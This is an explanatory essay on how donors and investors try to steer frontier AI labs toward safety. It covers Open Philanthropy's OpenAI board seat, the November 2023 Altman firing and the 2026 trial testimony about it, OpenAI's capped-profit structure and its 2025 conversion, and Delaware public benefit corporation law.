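Nonprofits have no shareholders, so a donor can get a board seat only by invitation, by contract or through a provision in the nonprofit's bylaws. In a company, shares that elect directors can give their holder far more power than a single seat would. Anthropic uses a special class of shares to let a trust choose most of its board.

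An observer attends meetings and reads the board's papers. OpenAI gave Microsoft an observer seat in November 2023. Until then, OpenAI's largest investor had no view into the board, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's billions can't buy a voting seat on new OpenAI board*. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, which removed a possible antitrust objection to the companies' close ties, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). OpenAI then decided to have no observers, although it had reportedly planned to offer a seat to an Apple executive. A charitable funder is less likely to worry antitrust regulators, unless it also owns a large stake in a competing lab.

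### Whom a director serves

Directors owe their duties to the organisation, even if a funder chose them. For nonprofit directors, Schizer described these duties as care, loyalty and fidelity to the mission. Suppose a foundation's programme officer joins a lab's board and learns that the lab plans to close its safety team. The officer can argue and vote against the plan, but generally cannot tell the foundation about it without the lab's permission. The officer may therefore be unable to share the most important fact with the foundation when it is deciding whether to renew its grant. The officer should also stay out of the board's discussions about what terms to accept from the foundation.

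These duties can help a safety funder when the recipient is a nonprofit whose mission includes safety. A director can then oppose a profitable product because it conflicts with the mission, which would be much harder to justify on the board of an ordinary company. But the director has to follow their own reading of the mission, and the funder cannot dictate how they vote. A funder that wants a power it can use in its own interest, such as a veto over a merger, should put it in a contract with the organisation.

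### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a different arrangement, which became its 2017 grant. OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years in general support, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would get a seat on OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

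Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to encourage alignment research, serious analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy had originally disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because developers might need to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017 it knew of no clear remaining disagreements, but it expected new ones.

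Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years. It would then ask whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's own involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI become one. It published no measure of success for either question, and the only consequence it mentioned was a decision on renewal.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that its technical advisers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure let readers take these ties into account, but it did not make the advisers' advice independent. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI was one of the two labs most worth a close relationship.

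Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year that Dario and Daniela Amodei launched Anthropic, a competing lab, with other former OpenAI employees. He was by then married to Daniela, Anthropic's president. Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. However, Open Philanthropy's account of the grant mentions no right to choose Karnofsky's successor. An organisation that wants lasting influence needs such a right, because a seat tied to one person ends when that person leaves.

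### Whether the grant was a mistake

An early critic, Hoffman (2017), argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that Open Philanthropy had given too much for its seat. The $30 million grant was about 3% of the roughly $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. He reasoned that if this share meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He worried that people deciding a year later where to put their money or effort would take it as a sign that experts approved of OpenAI.

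Readers of the essay objected that OpenAI had little need for the endorsement because it had famous founders and could already hire the people it wanted. One also pointed out that a pledge is not the same as cash. That objection looks stronger now, since OpenAI eventually received only about $137 million in cash donations. If this total includes Open Philanthropy's grant, the grant made up about 22% of it, which undermines Hoffman's argument that the price was low. But he had already answered that if the sum was large for OpenAI, Open Philanthropy had helped to expand an organisation he believed was making AI more dangerous.

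The grant's defenders say that OpenAI would have existed without the $30 million, but would probably have sought investors earlier and created its for-profit company before 2019, so the grant may even have delayed its shift to commercial work. They add that early backers of a new organisation commonly get board seats. Critics reply that frontier research involves luck. A lab with more money can run more experiments, and one impressive result may attract a much larger investor.

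The grant's effect on recruitment probably mattered more than the money. Microsoft later invested more than 400 times as much as Open Philanthropy gave, but in 2017 OpenAI was small enough for a few good researchers to make a difference. If the grant persuaded people worried about AI to work there, some would have done safety work and others would have helped build more powerful models. Nobody has shown how many would have joined without it.

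Even less is public about how Karnofsky used the seat. He has said that it let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage. He has also said that he does not accept that OpenAI has been a negative force, though he considers the question debatable. Supporters credit the seat with getting OpenAI to pay more attention to alignment, but say that confidentiality prevents them from giving details. Karnofsky was a director when OpenAI created the for-profit company, so it would be useful to know what he argued for. A funder that wants to learn from a board seat could agree at the start that its director may publish an account of major votes after, say, five years.

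### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board had far more formal power in 2023 than most donors could hope for. It controlled the for-profit company and could dismiss the chief executive, and no investor had a vote on it. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, most of its members lost their seats within a week.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. According to *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he thought it was "not feasible" until several departures left a board on which most members were not obviously friendly with Altman. Three of the nine directors had left during 2023. The remaining six were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. A majority now took four votes instead of five.

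Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo asked Sutskever for evidence of his concerns. He sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

On Friday 17 November, these four directors voted to remove Altman. They also took Brockman off the board, and he resigned from the company. The board explained publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Dupré 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that nobody had warned him (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

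By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company to employ the people leaving OpenAI. California Insider quotes Nadella as saying that he did not want them to start their own company or go to other employers. Over the weekend, the remaining directors also spoke to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea, but the other directors were more open to it. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

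OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be contrary to the mission. Sutskever recalled that Toner answered, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her answer is a defensible reading of a nonprofit director's duty, because the mission was to make AI benefit humanity and the company was only a means to that end. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but did not think OpenAI was in them.

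Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had become interim chief executive and was trying to rehire Altman and Brockman. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. More than 700 of about 750 employees then signed a letter saying they would quit unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men, according to Fortune (2023). Sutskever also signed a letter supporting Altman's return, and later said he was trying to save the company.

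On Tuesday, Altman texted with Microsoft's executives about who should sit on a new board. GeekWire reported on the messages after the 2026 trial made the names public. According to its report, Altman settled on proposing three directors: D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Altman would be chief executive without a board seat. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, considered Summers too risky, but Altman wrote that he would accept him to save OpenAI. The two sides reached an agreement that night. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Altman rejoined it in 2024.

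The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone work for his successor. Under California law, OpenAI could not stop its staff from joining a competitor, and Microsoft had the money and computing power to employ them. Nonprofit law expert Rose Chan Loui argues in *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* that the employees wanted Altman back because they all had an interest in the for-profit company. She adds that few people were left at the nonprofit to defend it. Some employees may also have been loyal to Altman, or angry that the board had explained so little.

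Fortune (2023) concluded that week that "the money won" and predicted that OpenAI would move further from its origins as a cautious, safety-minded lab. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that she had worried about the new directors because they lacked their predecessors' safety experience. OpenAI disbanded her team, which studied the risks of very advanced AI, at the end of 2024.

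### What witnesses said in 2026

The trial produced a fuller explanation of the firing than the board had given at the time. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported Toner's testimony that there was no single cause, but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. McCauley said the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what he told them. Altman rejected these descriptions and told the jury that he was honest.

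Murati testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. She said this was untrue. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) also quotes her complaint that he would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another. If her account is accurate, directors could not have relied on his reports to judge whether the company was following its own safety rules.

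However, the case the directors had prepared in 2023 was weak. Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati. He had not spoken to several people the memo named as witnesses, and he knew of no other director who had. He admitted in his deposition that he knew only second-hand whether Altman had wanted GPT-4 Turbo to go through the safety board. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Nadella called the firing "amateur city". The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, found that the old directors had been entitled to remove Altman but that his conduct had not required it.

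Better preparation might have helped. The directors could have hired their own lawyers, interviewed the witnesses, found a successor whom senior staff would accept, and published specific examples. They could also have warned Microsoft, although that would have given Altman's allies time to organise. Even a good explanation probably would not have persuaded 700 people to risk the value of their shares. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that Sutskever's stake was worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial. He testified that he had not worried about losing it when he changed his mind.

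Microsoft had influence at OpenAI without a board seat. Nadella objected to two candidates for the new board because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors. He testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his views and that the board was free to ignore his advice. The American Bazaar reported that Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 people and that OpenAI initially chose none of them, although one, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined in March 2024. McCauley thought Nadella wanted the old leadership back, but according to People Matters, Nadella denied demanding their return. Asked why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety, he said he did not think safety was the problem.

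GeekWire describes a January 2023 memo in which Smith projected a $92 billion return on Microsoft's $13 billion investment. A director appointed by a funder is likely to face investors with similar sums at stake whenever a safety decision threatens revenue.

OpenAI's lawyer also questioned Sutskever about old ties between funders and labs, including Toner's connection to Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei. A month before the firing, Toner had published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought publishing it was close to inappropriate for an OpenAI director, and at one point he supported removing her. None of this shows that the vote was meant to help Anthropic. Sutskever started the process, and he opposed the merger. But such ties make it easy for a chief executive's defenders to question a director's motives, so a safety funder should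 avoid appointing someone with close links to a competitor.

### Investors who backed Anthropic for safety reasons

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, tried to influence AI companies by owning part of them. He invested early in DeepMind, and Anthropic announced in 2021 that he had led its first funding round, which raised $124 million. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* quotes him explaining that he wants to "displace money that doesn't care". An investor who worries about AI might tolerate a delayed product or an expensive safety test that other investors would oppose.

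The investor who leads a round can often negotiate a board seat. Tallinn did not become a director of Anthropic, and little is public about his other rights. Two years later, Anthropic announced that Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, a conventional venture capital firm, had joined the board in connection with its third round. Bankman-Fried, who had also presented himself as a safety-minded funder, invested $500 million in Anthropic for non-voting shares. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, was a director of Anthropic until 2024.

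By 2023, Tallinn thought his strategy had failed. He was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded did not sign an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. He complained that the labs' leaders worried about the danger in private but publicly avoided steps to address it. Without a vote, he could do little more than argue with them or sell his shares. A single board seat might not have changed the outcome, because one director could not have justified the cost of a pause to the rest.

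Tallinn's money also displaced other investors only for a short time. Bankman-Fried's later investment alone was about four times Anthropic's whole first round. Tallinn has argued that well-known founders would have found the money elsewhere, so his investment did not speed up AI much. But if Anthropic could have replaced him that easily, he had little bargaining power to demand a board seat. He would have had more if the company had struggled to find other investors, but then his money would also have done more to get a new frontier lab started.

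## Capping what investors can earn

A capped-profit company limits each investor's return to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and any profit beyond that goes to a nonprofit. OpenAI had this structure from 2019 to 2025. The cap applies to every investor, whatever their motives, whereas Tallinn hoped to displace investors who cared less about safety than he did.

### How OpenAI's cap worked

By 2019, OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. As a nonprofit it could not sell shares, but an ordinary company would have owed its profits to investors. OpenAI (2019) wrote that no existing legal structure struck the right balance, so it created a partnership, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit's board. The partnership negotiated a cap on returns with each investor separately. It limited the first investors to 100 times their investment and expected to set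 lower caps for later investors as it made progress.

The caps fell. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that the $92 billion return Microsoft projected in 2023 was its "target redemption amount", about seven times its investment.

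Investors did not get ordinary shares. *Could OpenAI be the next tech giant?*, an article from September 2023, describes "profit-participation units", which were claims on future profits without ownership rights. OpenAI could reinvest all its profits until the board decided that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at every kind of intellectual task. Only directors without a financial stake could vote on payouts. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* puts early investors and employees ahead of Microsoft in line, and *How much do markets value Open AI?* gives Microsoft's reported percentages. Together they suggest this order:

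1. The first investors and employees receive payments up to their caps.
2. Microsoft receives 75% of profits until it has recovered its investment, then 49% until it reaches its own cap.
3. Once everyone has reached their caps, the nonprofit receives all remaining profits.

Suppose an investor puts in $10 million at a cap of 100 times, and the stake would be worth $5 billion without the cap. The investor receives $1 billion and the nonprofit receives $4 billion. In general, if *I* is the investment, *c* the multiple and *V* the uncapped value of the stake:

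investor receives the smaller of *V* and *c* × *I*

nonprofit receives *V* − *c* × *I*, or nothing if *V* is below the cap

If the stake is worth $600 million, the investor keeps all of it, and would also keep the full gain if it rose to $700 million. Below the cap, the investor therefore has the same financial reasons as any shareholder to want faster growth.

### What a cap can and cannot change

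The case for a cap is that it makes extreme gambles less attractive. Suppose the company in the example can keep selling its current products, which would make the stake worth $1 billion for certain. It could instead rush out a dangerous new model, with a 30% chance of making the stake worth $5 billion and a 70% chance of making it worthless. Without a cap, the gamble is worth $1.5 billion on average, so an investor who cares only about money prefers it. With the cap, the investor would get at most $1 billion, so the gamble is worth only $300 million on average.

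But with these odds, the cap changes the investor's choice only once the stake is worth more than $300 million, or 30 times the investment. When the stake is worth $10 million, the same choice is between a certain $10 million and a 30% chance of $50 million, and the cap affects neither amount. By the time a stake has grown thirtyfold, the company will already have done a great deal of capabilities work.

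The cap moves the financial reward for extreme success from investors to the nonprofit, which gives the nonprofit its own reason to gamble. In the example, it gets nothing from the safe choice and an average of $1.2 billion from the gamble. Safety then depends on a board that will turn down money for its own charity. The cap also doesn't restrict what the company works on, so OpenAI LP could spend all its money on larger models and still comply.

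The other argument for a cap is fairness. If AI brings enormous profits, a cap keeps most of them for the public. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* quotes Brockman's promise that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world". A donor who worries mainly that AI will concentrate wealth has good reason to value that promise, even if it does nothing to slow capabilities work.

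### How the cap loosened

Microsoft was not in the first round, and invested $1 billion in 2019 on separate terms. In emails that GeekWire found in court files, its finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that OpenAI's cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining". She expected Microsoft to profit mainly by selling cloud computing to OpenAI. That income was outside the cap, which covered only the return on the investment.

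The 2019 deal also gave Microsoft power over changes to the structure. These needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the partnership's money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. When the two companies negotiated another investment in 2021, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and wanted to make Microsoft "a bunch of money".

The press reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI did not announce this, but evidence at Musk's 2026 trial confirmed it for Microsoft. GeekWire reports that a footnote in Microsoft's January 2023 board memo described the increase, and Nadella confirmed the memo's figures in court. Luciano-Adams adds that the target would also rise with inflation.

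A cap that grows by 20% a year doubles in about four years and grows roughly sixfold in ten. In the earlier example, ten annual increases would raise the investor's limit from $1 billion to about $6.2 billion. The investor would then keep the whole $5 billion stake, and the nonprofit would get nothing instead of $4 billion.

Investors could reasonably argue for some increase in the cap, because OpenAI could delay paying them indefinitely and a fixed sum loses value over time. But an adjustment for inflation would have preserved the cap's real value. Raising it by 20% a year meant that, once an investment reached its cap, the nonprofit could gain only if the company kept growing faster than that. Musk claimed that the 2023 deal had removed the caps, but the $92 billion target suggests that Microsoft still had one.

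### From capped interests to ordinary shares

By 2024, OpenAI's newer investors objected to the claims ahead of theirs as well as to their own caps. Holmes, Drew and Koehn reported in *Why Microsoft Will Likely Keep Its Iron Grip on OpenAI's Future Profits* that some hoped Microsoft would give up part of its share of future profits, because that share made their own stakes less valuable. Microsoft could veto such a change and did not want one as part of the funding round. In December 2024, OpenAI announced plans to replace its capped-profit structure (Fortune, 2024).

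Pressure on OpenAI to restructure grew in 2025. Investors in its two latest funding rounds could reportedly demand back up to $26.6 billion if it missed its restructuring deadlines. According to GeekWire, a financing led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of the year.

Altman gave a different reason in May 2025. He wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many successful AGI companies. Critics replied that if OpenAI expected smaller profits, the caps would rarely apply, so investors would have no reason to want them removed. This argument is persuasive for a cap of 100 times the original investment, but much less so for later investors, who could reach a single-digit cap even if OpenAI did not dominate AGI.

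On 28 October 2025, OpenAI exchanged all the capped interests for ordinary shares with no limit on returns. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the division:

- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, worth about $130 billion.
- Microsoft received about 27%.
- Current and former employees and other investors received 47%.

The Foundation also kept control of the company. In place of its claim on profits above the caps, it got a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a set price. The warrant gives the Foundation more shares only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares increases the further the price is above that threshold. A tenfold rise requires growth of about 16.6% a year, and a larger one would make OpenAI worth more than $5 trillion even if it issued no new shares.

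Removing the cap could benefit early investors such as the University of Michigan, which put in $20 million. The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI* reports that a trial exhibit listed a target of $2 billion. This was the limit on Michigan's return under the old terms, although the article treats it as the stake's current value. The Next Web expected the return to exceed 100 times the investment if Michigan held its stake until OpenAI went public at $1 trillion. OpenAI had therefore removed the cap shortly before it might have begun to limit the first investors' returns.

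OpenAI had warned in 2019 that it might update the structure "as the world changes". The board that agreed to give up the nonprofit's claim also controlled the company that needed the new money, so it had competing interests. A stronger version of the cap would give the profits above it to an outside charity and require that charity's consent to any change. The charity could refuse or negotiate a high price without worrying about the company's next funding round. But investors would probably demand a higher cap at the start or put their money elsewhere.

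### Did the nonprofit get a fair price?

The nonprofit did much better than early rumours suggested. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, notes that the original plan was rumoured to give it about $30 billion. Musk and other investors had made an unsolicited $97.4 billion offer for control of OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). Delaware's attorney general, who had to review the deal, hired the investment bank Moelis to examine it (Delaware News, 2025) and did not object to the final terms.

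However, professional estimates of OpenAI's value were far apart. GeekWire reports that Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued the company at $122–177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. The deal used $500 billion. A higher valuation makes the Foundation's 26% look more generous, but it also raises the value of the claim the Foundation gave up.

Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI would have to pay out $275 billion for all its investors to reach their targets. The nonprofit was one of those investors, with a target of $6.08 billion, about 2% of the total. He questioned whether Microsoft's contribution was 15 times as important as the nonprofit's. Not counting annual increases in the targets, everything above $275 billion would have gone to the nonprofit.

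The table compares that claim with a 26% stake, with all figures in billions of dollars. It leaves out the warrant, the nonprofit's own $6 billion target, inflation adjustments and any investors who joined after 2023. The third column gives the figures if every target rises by 20% ten times before OpenAI pays anyone.

| Total OpenAI pays out | Nonprofit's claim under the 2023 caps | The same claim after ten increases | 26% of the total |
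|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 225 | 0 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 725 | 0 | 260 |
| 3,000 | 2,725 | 1,300 | 780 |
| 30,900 | 30,600 | 29,200 | 8,000 |

Without the cap increases, the nonprofit's old claim is worth more than its new 26% stake once OpenAI pays out more than about $370 billion. After ten increases, OpenAI would have to pay out more than $2.3 trillion. The 2023 change therefore made the old claim much less valuable in all but the most extreme outcomes, which made it easier to argue in 2025 that 26% was a fair price for it.

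Critics think those extreme outcomes matter most. The last row comes from a scenario in thezvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, which uses economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth. In that scenario, the exchange costs the nonprofit more than $20 trillion, minus whatever the warrant brings in. Even at a 1% probability, the expected loss would be over $200 billion before discounting for the wait, which is more than the Foundation's entire stake was worth at the time of the deal.

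No bank can estimate such a probability with any confidence. OpenAI argued that the Foundation now has major resources "before AGI arrives", whereas it might have waited decades for profits above the caps. By May 2026, according to testimony, the Foundation's stake was worth almost $200 billion. *John Coates, OpenAI’s expert witness, is running a demolition derby* (2026) reports that Coates said he would rather have 30% of $200 billion than a larger share of a much smaller company. That is a good argument for taking outside investment, but it does not show that 26% was the right share.

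The deal looks reasonable for a foundation that wants to fund charitable work soon, but much worse for a public that wanted protection against one company capturing most of the gains from AGI. Only the warrant could make up the difference. OpenAI promises "significant additional equity" but does not say how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference it would make up.

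### Other companies and the windfall clause

No other frontier lab is known to have capped its investors' returns. In an analysis from around January 2024, The Information found that most AI developers had chosen traditional structures that appeal to investors. A lab that caps returns when others don't has to compete with them for money, and OpenAI's experience is unlikely to encourage other labs to try it.

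A "windfall clause" would restrict investors less. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits that are extremely large relative to the world economy. Suppose a company promises 20% of its annual profit above 1% of world output. If world output is $120 trillion, the threshold is $1.2 trillion, and a company that earns $1.7 trillion in a year gives away $100 billion.

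An ordinary company could sign such a clause without a nonprofit parent or special shares. Signing would cost little at first because profits on that scale seem remote, and O'Keefe and colleagues hoped that companies would agree for this reason while nobody knew who would earn the windfall. But because those profits are so remote, the clause does nothing to counter everyday commercial pressure. A company could double its spending on capabilities work every year and owe nothing until it was making more than a trillion dollars. By then it would have enormous resources to fight the clause in court, and the people who signed it might have left.

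## Writing the mission into the company's charter

Even a strict cap on profits leaves directors without guidance for when the safer choice costs money. A company can provide that guidance in its charter, the founding document that states its purpose and its shareholders' rights. In Delaware, where most large American companies register, a company usually does this by becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), as Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company have.

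### What Delaware law asks of directors

A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, this can be a positive effect or the reduction of a negative one, so a company could make preventing AI accidents its purpose. But the founders choose the wording. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". That purpose includes building advanced AI, so capabilities work is consistent with the charter as long as it is responsible.

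The directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated benefit. The statute does not rank them. Suppose a lab finds that a new model sometimes helps with cyberattacks, and that waiting three months for a fix would cost $1 billion in sales. Directors who decide to wait can cite the company's purpose. Directors of an ordinary company would have to argue that waiting benefits shareholders in the long run, for example by protecting the company's reputation, although courts usually accept such arguments.

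Directors who release the model at once can say they considered the risk and decided the revenue would pay for safety research. The law protects both decisions if the directors were informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" of what they did. It therefore allows directors to put the mission first but does little to make them do so.

Owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the three interests has not acted in bad faith or disloyally. This matters because a Delaware company can excuse its directors from paying damages for careless but loyal decisions.

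At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement on its progress. The statement must give the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about that progress, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board picks the standards, and the company doesn't have to publish the statement. The charter or bylaws can, however, require more frequent statements, publication, and an outside standard or certification. An early investor could ask for all of these with little burden on the company, and for a charter term that treats directors' failure to balance the required interests as a breach of the duty of loyalty.

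### Easier to join and easier to leave

When Delaware created the PBC in 2013, a company needed approval from 90% of its shares to become one and from two-thirds to stop being one. Shareholders who opposed becoming a PBC could demand that the company buy their shares at a fair price. The state lowered the 90% requirement to two-thirds in 2015. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still had a section on these votes and buy-outs, but the legislature removed it in 2020. A company can now generally become a PBC, or stop being one, with approval from an ordinary majority of the voting shares.

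The high thresholds had discouraged companies from adopting the PBC form, particularly those with many shareholders. Lowering them made it easier for an existing company to adopt a mission, but it also lets a majority end a company's PBC status. If 55% of the votes favour leaving, the company can now leave, whereas under the old rule the other 45% could have stopped it.

The replacement section forbids a nonprofit without shares from merging with a public benefit corporation, although the nonprofit's managers may still be able to sell or transfer its assets.

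### Who can sue

PBC directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit. A donor, a user or a victim of an AI accident therefore cannot sue the directors for neglecting the mission. State attorneys general supervise charities, but their authority does not normally extend to a for-profit company's mission.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they need a minimum holding, alone or together:

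private company: 2% of the outstanding shares

listed company: 2% of the outstanding shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less

At the $1.5 trillion valuation reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), 2% of Anthropic's shares would cost $30 billion. Because Anthropic is listed, shareholders need only $2 million worth between them, one fifteen-thousandth as much. That is about 24,100 shares at the offering price of $83, or about 20,600 at the first day's closing price of $97.17, reported in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

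A foundation could easily buy that many shares. But to sue on the company's behalf, it generally must also have owned shares when the directors made the decision, so it cannot wait for a scandal before buying. It also has to ask the board to act first, or show that asking would be pointless. Any damages would go to the company, which makes the case unattractive to lawyers who work for a share of the winnings. The foundation would probably have to pay for the lawsuit itself and ask for an order that changes the company's conduct.

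### The first court ruling

No Delaware court is known to have enforced a public benefit corporation's (PBC's) public purpose against its directors. The first ruling on PBC directors' duties came on 29 July 2026, in a case brought by shareholders whose complaint was financial.

MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation, lends to international students. In January 2025 it urgently needed cash to meet the terms of its debts. Two investment funds offered $20 million in a deal that would also convert nearly $109 million of existing debt into shares, raising their combined holding from about 25% to nearly 85%. Shareholders with more than half of the stock objected and asked for a vote. A committee of independent directors approved the deal without a vote, and shareholders with nearly 30% of the stock sued.

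In ordinary Delaware companies, directors who sell control must try to get shareholders the best price reasonably available. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), the judge, Nathan Cook, held that directors of a public benefit corporation do not have this duty, because they must also weigh the public benefit and the people the company affects. He left open whether courts should examine such sales more strictly than everyday decisions. He dismissed the case because the shareholders had not shown that the committee was uninformed or had a conflict of interest.

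If one buyer offers $50 billion and plans to close the safety team, and another offers $40 billion and promises to keep it, a lab's directors can take the lower offer. They could probably take the higher one too, as long as they considered the consequences. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that a rational, informed and disinterested board should have significant protection. Anthropic's filing lists their law firm, Wilson Sonsini, among the lawyers for the offering.

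MPower's deal also shows how a company short of cash can hand over control of its mission. The funds gained the right to appoint seven directors, and the company needed both funds' consent to change its corporate documents. Once the funds held 85% of the shares, they could have voted to end MPower's PBC status without anyone else's support, though nothing suggests that they wanted it to stop lending to students.

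### How benefit companies have fared

Musk's company xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023, the year he founded it. Nevada's form resembles Delaware's, but according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, xAI had to publish a report on its public impact every year, a stricter duty than Delaware's. State records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* show that xAI ended the status in May 2024, during Musk's first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. The change became widely known only in August 2025. Investors who care about a company's benefit status should therefore have a contract that requires the company to notify them before changing it.

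In *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure*, Idris counted only four nonprofits or benefit corporations among 96 American generative AI start-ups. Investors do not seem to refuse such companies outright. Dorff, Hicks and Solomon found in *The Future or Fancy?* (2021) that venture capital funds invested about $2.5 billion in nearly 300 public benefit corporations (PBCs) between 2013 and 2019. This shows that PBCs can raise money, but it could also mean that investors do not expect the form to cost them anything.

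Studies of what these companies do after raising money are scarcer. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), the law professor Haskell Murray looked for the annual reports that many states require benefit corporations to publish, and found that fewer than 10% of the companies in his sample had complied. Most were small and new, and may not have known about the rule. A frontier lab has lawyers who will file its report on time, so the bigger concern is that the report will measure the wrong things.

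Evidence from the stock market is thinner still. The blogger aspadari, in *Bcorps B Boomin*, thinks benefit companies have performed fairly well, but a company can perform well without keeping to its mission after listing. Etsy, an online marketplace, is a discouraging example, although it was never a PBC. It went public in 2015 with a private certificate for socially responsible companies, which it could keep only by becoming a benefit corporation. Etsy let the certificate lapse in 2017, after activist investors demanded higher profits and the chief executive left.

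In an abstract posted on LexBlog, UCLA legal scholar Andrew Muchin Goldblatt argues that Delaware designed the public benefit corporation (PBC) for businesses that want to add a public purpose, and that its safeguards don't work as intended when an organisation that began with a mission adopts the form to pursue profit. Becoming a PBC gives a business's directors more freedom to consider the public, but a nonprofit that moves its work into a PBC gives its directors a new duty to consider shareholders.

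### Whether legal form changes what labs do

In a comparison published by the AI Now Institute in November 2026, Lévesque examines the structure and conduct of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three companies say they want AI to benefit humanity, so if their different legal forms had a strong effect, they should behave differently when that aim conflicts with profit. Lévesque concludes that all three put financial interest first, which suggests that their legal forms do not have a strong effect.

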